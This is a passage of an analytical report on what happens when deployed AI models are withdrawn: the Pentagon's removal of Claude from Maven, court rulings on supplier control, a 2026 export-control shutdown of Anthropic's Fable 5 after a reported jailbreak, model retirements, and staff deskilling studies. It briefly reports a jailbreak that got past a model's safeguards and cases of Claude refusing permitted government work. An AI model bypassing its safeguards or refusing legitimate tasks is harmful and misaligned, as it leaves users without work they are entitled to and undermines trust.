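The removal therefore took up to 220 days, which was slower than the government ordered but much faster than Saunders feared. His forecast may have been reasonable for the case he described, replacing a whole system, but here Maven stayed in place and Palantir changed the model inside it. The department also controls its own security approvals, so it could speed them up, whereas an insurer waiting for a regulator could not. It isn't clear whether the department put more people on the reviews or reviewed less. If it reviewed less, some of the risk of the move remains in the new systems.

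Accounts also conflict over when Claude left Maven. The BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still in active use for data analysis the week before the report, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). If the sources meant Maven, the best-known place where the military used Claude to sort and analyse data, their account contradicts Michael's statement that the Maven work had moved months earlier.

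Both accounts could be true. The late use might have been in the last tenth of systems, or Palantir might have moved its main software off Claude while some teams kept using older workflows. Michael had an interest in showing progress, and the BBC's sources may have known about only their own part of a very large organisation. The date of Claude's removal from Maven remains unsettled until someone publishes a dated record of which systems used which model.

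The department also may not have given up Anthropic's technology completely. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in about April. The government and Anthropic were discussing how to use Mythos for cybersecurity at the time. The ban on Anthropic, though permanent, evidently allowed some exceptions while it was in force.

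### What took the seven months

Installing another model took very little of that time. A source close to Palantir told *Scientific American* that "it's simple to swap out the models", and the magazine reported that a swap on a classified network would take minutes. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on those networks within hours of the blacklisting, so the department did not have to spend months finding a willing supplier.

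Approvals were a more plausible cause of delay, because any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that installing even Microsoft Office takes many months. Only one large language model had been through this process for classified networks, so the department had to start reviewing replacements after it had decided to remove Claude, and the reviews used up time before the deadline.

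Removing Claude also meant changing the workflows built around it. One of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software as well as replace the model. The developers' agents also had to be rebuilt, and there were presumably many similar small tools that no contract mentioned. The department had to order contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it did not already know.

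Retraining people may take longest, and the date Claude was removed doesn't show when that retraining is finished. Operators had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, and so trust it too much in the early months. The risk was highest for the heaviest users, who had the most habits to unlearn.

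Opinions differ on whether the new models work as well as Claude. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. In a complaint about GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents, another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Because of that restriction, the comparison is weak evidence about the models. Testing the old and new models on the same intelligence tasks would give much better evidence than any of these remarks.

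Michael also said that, whatever one thinks of the dispute, the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, because that model might also have fallen behind its rivals. The department now wants several models, which should make the next removal quicker because the alternatives will already be approved. Workflows written for one model will still need rebuilding, however, and the department will still face suppliers' conditions. According to *Scientific American*, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

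### What the courts decided about control

The litigation raised the question, relevant to any deployer, of how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model would "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, exactly six months after the original order. It found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the copies of the model on the department's systems, or see the military's prompts. A deployed model is static, so to change it Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The table lists the court's findings on Anthropic's three safeguards.

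| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model behaves | Also shapes how the model behaves |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Sets contractual limits | Sets fewer limits, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |

By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public statements. The court held that the ban was unlawful retaliation for that speech, but noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

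On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a particular overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

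The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The California court focused mainly on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, and the appeals court on what Anthropic had trained into it beforehand. Running a model where its supplier can't reach it protects a deployer from a remote shutdown, but the model may still refuse a task. The law in the California case also covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the appeals case covers manipulation by "any person", which is much easier to apply to an American company that openly limits its product.

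The appeals court's worry about refusals is legitimate, but it is less clear that refusals amount to this kind of security risk. One example the government used in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts because it was using the commercial model instead of a government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That looks like an ordinary product fault. The military could run its own tests for similar refusals, although tests can miss rare ones.

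Anthropic said it had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. An unnamed executive had asked a software vendor about that use, and Amodei confirmed to the department before the ban that it was fine. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it. However, a commander might not welcome even a question from a supplier during an operation, and the appeals judges were willing to defer to that concern.

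Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao had also stressed at the hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since the replacements are black boxes too. The majority's case is stronger where it relies on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term that the department considered essential, because that refusal is specific to Anthropic.

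The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. The judges disagreed over the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. (The Clearinghouse's summary says she thought it did, but this appears to be an error.) Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed with the ruling, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

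That request was still pending in mid-November. Even if Anthropic wins, the department won't have to take Claude back. Doing so would require security approval for the new model, and staff would have to adapt the workflows they had just rebuilt for other models.

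## When the supplier or a government switches the system off

The US Department of Defense took about seven months to stop using Claude. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce caused two newer Anthropic models to be shut down worldwide in less than five hours, although none of the customers using them had decided to stop.

Several parties besides the deployer can stop a hosted model. The provider can retire it for everyone, suspend one customer's account, or refuse a use that its terms forbid. A cloud host or an integrator can withdraw whatever it resells. The government of the provider's home country can order any of these companies to cut off access, and sometimes a request is enough. Some weeks before the June shutdown, US officials asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic quickly complied, according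 to a source cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

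Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the service's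 notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Fable responded at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, but the request at 9:59 failed with a message to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

The government had ordered a partial stop, but it became total because Anthropic couldn't cut off one group of users without cutting off the rest. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that to separate them, a provider would have to collect citizenship details from all its customers, and that making sure resellers and their customers did the same would be even harder. Even with a nationality check, only American users and companies would have kept access, so a European insurer would still have lost the models.

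### The evidence and the legal basis

The government has not published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the jailbreak enabled a "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

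Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

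Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In July he told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the government's assessment.

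Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. That second rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world.

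It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government might answer that foreign companies can extract Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But engineers can also, with much labor, recover source code from a compiled program, and the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still excludes compiled programs. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology.

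No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The bureau can therefore try this again, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal.

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but wrote in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, along with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism.

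### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable stayed off. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

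Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

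The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8 instead. A company that had tested Fable on 10 June would have had to test it again in July, although the model's name and weights were the same.

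### What customers did in the meantime

Most customers moved to another model. All of Anthropic's other models remained available, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot suspended only Fable, as GitHub (2026) told users on 12 June. The damage was small largely because Fable had been public for only three days, and Forrester found that most large companies had not yet built it into anything important. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government stopped a model that companies had used for a year and had adapted their prompts, agents and staff habits to fit.

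Some organisations may have relied on the suspended models without knowing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model. An insurer with that setting could have started using Fable on 9 June without anyone deciding to. The firm advised clients to find every direct and indirect connection to the two models, check whether their rules and contracts allowed the substitute, and record when access ended and what replaced it.

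In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner advised companies not to accept Anthropic's suggested substitute automatically, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. It added that processes that had depended on the most advanced abilities might have to "fail back" to people.

Nobody could tell customers how long the stop would last. Vercel, which resells access to many models, wrote that it did not know "if or when" Fable would return (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Customers therefore had to choose between using a temporary fallback and moving to another supplier without knowing which they needed.

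Legion, whose developers included Canadians working from Canada, called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is a strong claim about losing a three-day-old model while other Claude models were still available, though Legion also argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it lost. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint asserted a contractual right to use Fable. The contract couldn't keep the model running against a government order, and Legion sued the government, not Anthropic.

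The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access while it was evaluating these two models. The order therefore interrupted some of the work that could have shown whether they were safe to turn back on.

### Retirements and closed accounts

Providers routinely withdraw models for commercial reasons, usually with notice. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Resellers set their own dates. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 March that Claude Sonnet 4 would leave Copilot on 1 May, then postponed this to 6 May. It gave 11 days' notice for a faster version of Opus 4.6 (GitHub, *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)*, 2026). On 31 July it announced that it would remove six models on 1 September, though individual subscribers on annual plans could keep one of them (GitHub, 2026).

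On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o or had organised their work around it. After they protested, OpenAI returned it to paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should let users control which model they get, or at least show them which one is answering. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 (Tony Kim, *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5*, 2026). This time it gave 15 days' notice, which may not be enough to meet Altman's promise.

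Microsoft's cut-offs in 2025 each affected a single customer. In July it blocked Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from email and other services after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. Neither India, where Nayara has its headquarters, nor the United States, where Microsoft has its own, had imposed these sanctions.

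In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The newspaper reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the August article, so disabling the services probably didn't stop the surveillance.

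| Withdrawal | Who decided | Notice to users | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | Back within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Users moved to newer models |
| Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot, May 2026 | GitHub | 36 days | GitHub suggested a replacement |
| Opus 4.6 (fast) from Copilot, June 2026 | GitHub | 11 days | GitHub suggested a replacement |
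| Nayara Energy's email, July 2025 | Microsoft | None | Back after about a week |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, through Anthropic | A few hours at most | Back after about 18 days, with new filters |

Advance notice would reduce the insurer's costs. Suppose its claims system works well, but someone else switches the model off for 18 days. If the insurer's temporary team needs 10 days to get started, the stop costs €1.08 million (10 days at €100,000 and 8 at €10,000). If the team needs one day, the stop costs €270,000. With 11 days' notice, even a team that needs 10 days could be ready in time, and the stop would cost only €180,000.

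The permanent retirement of a model is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, checking the insurer's 40 workflows on a new model took 120 person-weeks. The insurer would need 14 people working full time to finish within 60 days, 27 to finish within 32 days, and 77 to finish within 11 days. Most deployers given 11 days would presumably switch to the new model before checking their workflows on it.

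### A switch that works for everyone at once

Fable 5 was among the most reversible AI systems ever deployed, judged by how quickly it could be withdrawn from public use. Anthropic described it as available to hundreds of millions of people, and it was gone the same evening. But its deployers had no say in when it stopped or came back. The withdrawal was fast, and deployers had no control over it, because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Deployers of an open-weight model keep control of their own copies, but nobody can recall every copy if the model turns out to help attackers.

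"Reversible" is therefore ambiguous in arguments about AI policy. A regulator may mean that somebody can halt a model quickly, while a hospital needs to know that it can choose when to stop using the model and still treat its patients. A government can want both. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and three months later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable.

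The main argument for a central switch is that some harms fall on people who are not customers. If a model helps criminals break into power companies, the criminals won't stop using it, and an honest deployer can't prevent the break-ins by stopping its own use. Only the provider, or a government acting through it, can cut off every user within hours. The government's complaint in June was also reasonable. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

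However, Lutnick's order didn't cover Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws, so if Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

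Political pressure is harder to judge. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That reason would be politically neutral if the danger came from the model's general abilities, but the evidence was a jailbreak that reportedly revealed nothing unique to Mythos. But Anthropic was not the government's only target. Thomas and colleagues report that the government also got OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month. That was a request before release, however, which disrupts customers much less than an order afterwards.

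Many Europeans saw the shutdown as a warning about depending on American suppliers. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a step towards making such cut-offs normal. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that it was probably a safety measure carried out using the wrong legal tool, since Americans lost the models too. The commentary seems right about the motive, but a French company without a fallback would have been in the same position whatever the motive. Buying from a European provider would put the power to cut off access under a different government, with some loss of quality. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, conceded that week that his company did not yet own the best models, according to The Next Web.

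Incentives can also distort the decision to stop a system. The insurer in the first example kept a harmful system running because most of the harm fell on claimants, and other deployers may stop too rarely for the same reason. Governments may stop systems too readily, because the backlog after a shutdown falls on customers rather than on the official who ordered it. Giving the decision entirely to either one therefore doesn't solve the problem.

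Longer notice would protect deployers, but it isn't always possible. A government that believes a model is helping attackers now can't reasonably wait ten days, and a customer can use a warning to remove its data quickly, as the Israeli unit did. Whoever orders the stop should usually be able to say what would end it. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would decide when access returned (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). If customers had been told those criteria on 12 June, they would have known whether to arrange overtime or start looking for another supplier.

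## Loss of the staff and skills needed to work without the system

Overtime is a useful fallback only if the insurer still has people who can settle claims without the AI system. It had a whole department of them when it switched the system on. Since then the fallback has been getting weaker, probably without anyone intending it. Managers leave posts unfilled, the remaining staff stop handling ordinary claims, nobody updates the written procedures, and new recruits never learn the old method.

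### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this loss of skill in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly has to step in when something abnormal happens. That takes more skill than ordinary running, but the operator now gets less practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects back and forth. The unpractised operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the last correction.

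Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. A claims handler who takes over 300 half-settled claims at noon, when a system is stopped, would similarly need time to learn where each one stands.

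The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely step in. An insurer whose claims system has run well for three years may therefore be less able to work without it than one whose system breaks down every month.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Bainbridge made an argument supported by studies of plant operators. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in doctors who use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

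The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they averaged 28 years of experience. According to The Hospitalist, two of the researchers said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

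This was an observational study, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every other way in which patients from the waiting lists might have differed. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean. Advanced adenomas and cancers, the most dangerous findings, were not detected less often.

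The examinations with AI raise a further doubt. In the later period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the 734 patients they examined with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent of patients examined without it in the earlier period. AI normally raises detection, by 8.1 percentage points in an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their rate with AI should have been higher than the earlier unaided rate. So either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful even when using AI.

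Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, because the doctors were still doing 47 per cent of these examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. According to The Decoder, experts recommend regular practice without AI, but if this explanation is right, such practice may not be enough, since these doctors were already getting it.

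No replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The study is a good reason to run the randomised crossover trials it calls for, but the 6-point figure is too uncertain to use in planning.

### Losing the habit of effort

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments which suggest that effort can fall much faster than skill. Participants solved fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. After at most 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it.

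That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had dropped participants who did badly on the early problems, and AI could help weak participants pass that filter. A second experiment with a fairer filter found 71 against 77 per cent. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the participants had presumably become less willing to work at them. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and people with a job at stake might try harder. The test was also too short to show how long the effect lasts.

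In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. But it fits a finding by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, cited by Wu (2026) in *AIDA*, that customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. Staff who still do the work themselves, with advice from an AI system, may keep or even improve their skills. The insurer's handlers are in a worse position because they see only the claims the system passes to them.

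### Bans and outages

The best-known evidence on sudden removal comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. The figure covers only the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would release finished software, and total activity did not fall.

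Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their first version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reports different results. They studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after. They found no significant effect on overall output. But Italian programmers became roughly a third less likely to close an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

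*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months around the same ban and found that losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4 per cent. The two later results are compatible, since software takes weeks to design, write and test, and four days may be too short for a loss to show. Both results come from a period when ChatGPT was about four months old, other AI tools remained available, and many Italians got around the block.

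Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 companies between January 2025 and October 2026, a period of heavier reliance. Wu matched the outages to the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade, because these show when someone releases a new trading program and what the existing ones do. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new program fell by a third. It was again a third below normal two days later, then apparently rebounded. Over the four days, the total was about 15 per cent lower than it would have been without the outage.

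Most trading by existing programs continued as usual, because those programs don't call a language model while they trade. A company that uses AI to write software can therefore keep using that software after losing the AI. The insurer doesn't have this protection, because its system calls the model for every claim.

Outages have become common enough to test many deployers' fallbacks. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted days when user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

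But a short outage is an easy test of whether staff can work without a system, because they can wait for it to end. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to work without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, and others accepted lower standards, such as imperfect English in emails to a professor. Neither approach would get an insurer through a 30-day suspension. The participants also often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. If an insurer plans its fallback by asking staff how quickly they could settle a claim by hand, their estimates will probably be too optimistic.

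### Skill, headcount and knowledge of the process

Oh and colleagues attribute these difficulties to reorganised work rather than lost skill. The distinction matters because training won't help a team that is competent but too small.

Suppose the insurer receives 500 claims a day and once had 25 handlers who each settled 20 a day. The table shows what happens if it stops its AI system for 30 days. In the rows with faded skills, each handler settles 15 claims a day.

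| State of the fallback | Handlers | Claims settled a day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was before the AI system | 25 | 500 | 0 |
| Skills have faded, no posts cut | 25 | 375 | 3,750 |
| Posts cut, skills intact | 5 | 100 | 12,000 |
| Posts cut and skills faded | 5 | 75 | 12,750 |

In this example, the job cuts add far more to the backlog than the remaining handlers' loss of skill. If those five handlers regained their old speed, the backlog would shrink by only 750 claims. The insurer needs 20 more people, and if its rivals automated at the same time, there may be few experienced handlers to hire. It could keep former staff on call for a fee, but that gets harder as they retire or forget the work.

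Large job cuts are not yet the usual result of adopting AI, at least in Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys on chatbots to official employment records and ruled out effects on hours or earnings larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers had instead changed what people did. This is reassuring about headcount but much less so about skill, because a claims handler who now checks marketing text, for example, is still employed but out of practice at handling claims.

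Recruitment may be a bigger problem. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes research that found a notable fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, including software development and customer service. SIEPR treats AI as only part of the explanation. Even an employer that keeps hiring gradually loses the old method if new staff learn only the AI system. If 15 per cent of a team leaves each year and recruits replace them, after five years only 44 per cent of the team will have done the work by hand (0.85 to the fifth power). Practice can't restore a skill people never had, so newcomers need training in the old method, preferably while someone who knows it is still there to teach them.

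An organisation can lose knowledge of the process even if its staff stay and keep practising. Suppose the insurer changes its rules on flood damage, and an engineer adds the new rule to the system's prompt but nobody updates the claims manual. If the system stops a year later, a skilled handler who follows the manual will settle flood claims wrongly. The insurer can prevent this with little extra work by requiring that every change to the system's rules also goes into the manual.

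The old forms, logins and software have to keep working too. A tool that people still use for other purposes is ideal, as Excel was for some Pentagon staff who lost Claude. Bainbridge points out that written procedures can't cover every case, so operators have to fill the gaps using skills they may have lost.

### Skills that are not worth keeping

Preserving every skill that AI replaces would be wasteful. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues, a graduate student in computer science, didn't expect to ever need to write code without AI and saw no need to learn how. That is reasonable for someone whose code can wait until the service comes back. Bainbridge likewise thought that a process should shut down automatically if shutting it down is simple and cheap. When a failure unfolds within seconds, people can't respond in time however well they have practised, so the response has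 to be automatic. If nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

Losing some skill can also be acceptable if the system improves results enough. If the colonoscopy figures are accurate, AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients then gain on average as long as 8.1(1 − *u*) > 6*u*, where *u* is the share of examinations done without AI, so *u* must be below 57 per cent. A hospital whose AI fails a few days a year would be well within that limit. However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the 8.1 points overstate the benefit, because the doctors in those trials may have performed worse than usual without AI. In their own data, detection with AI was no better than it had been before the centres introduced it.

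The case for letting staff lose a skill is strongest when a second automated system can take over and doesn't share the first one's faults. Suppose each of two systems is down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. If 27 per cent of each system's downtime comes from a shared cloud company, both are down together for about 24 hours a year. The 27 per cent is borrowed from Wu, who attributes that share of AI outages with a stated cause to cloud services and other upstream suppliers. It is only a rough guide, since 95 per cent of status reports give no cause.

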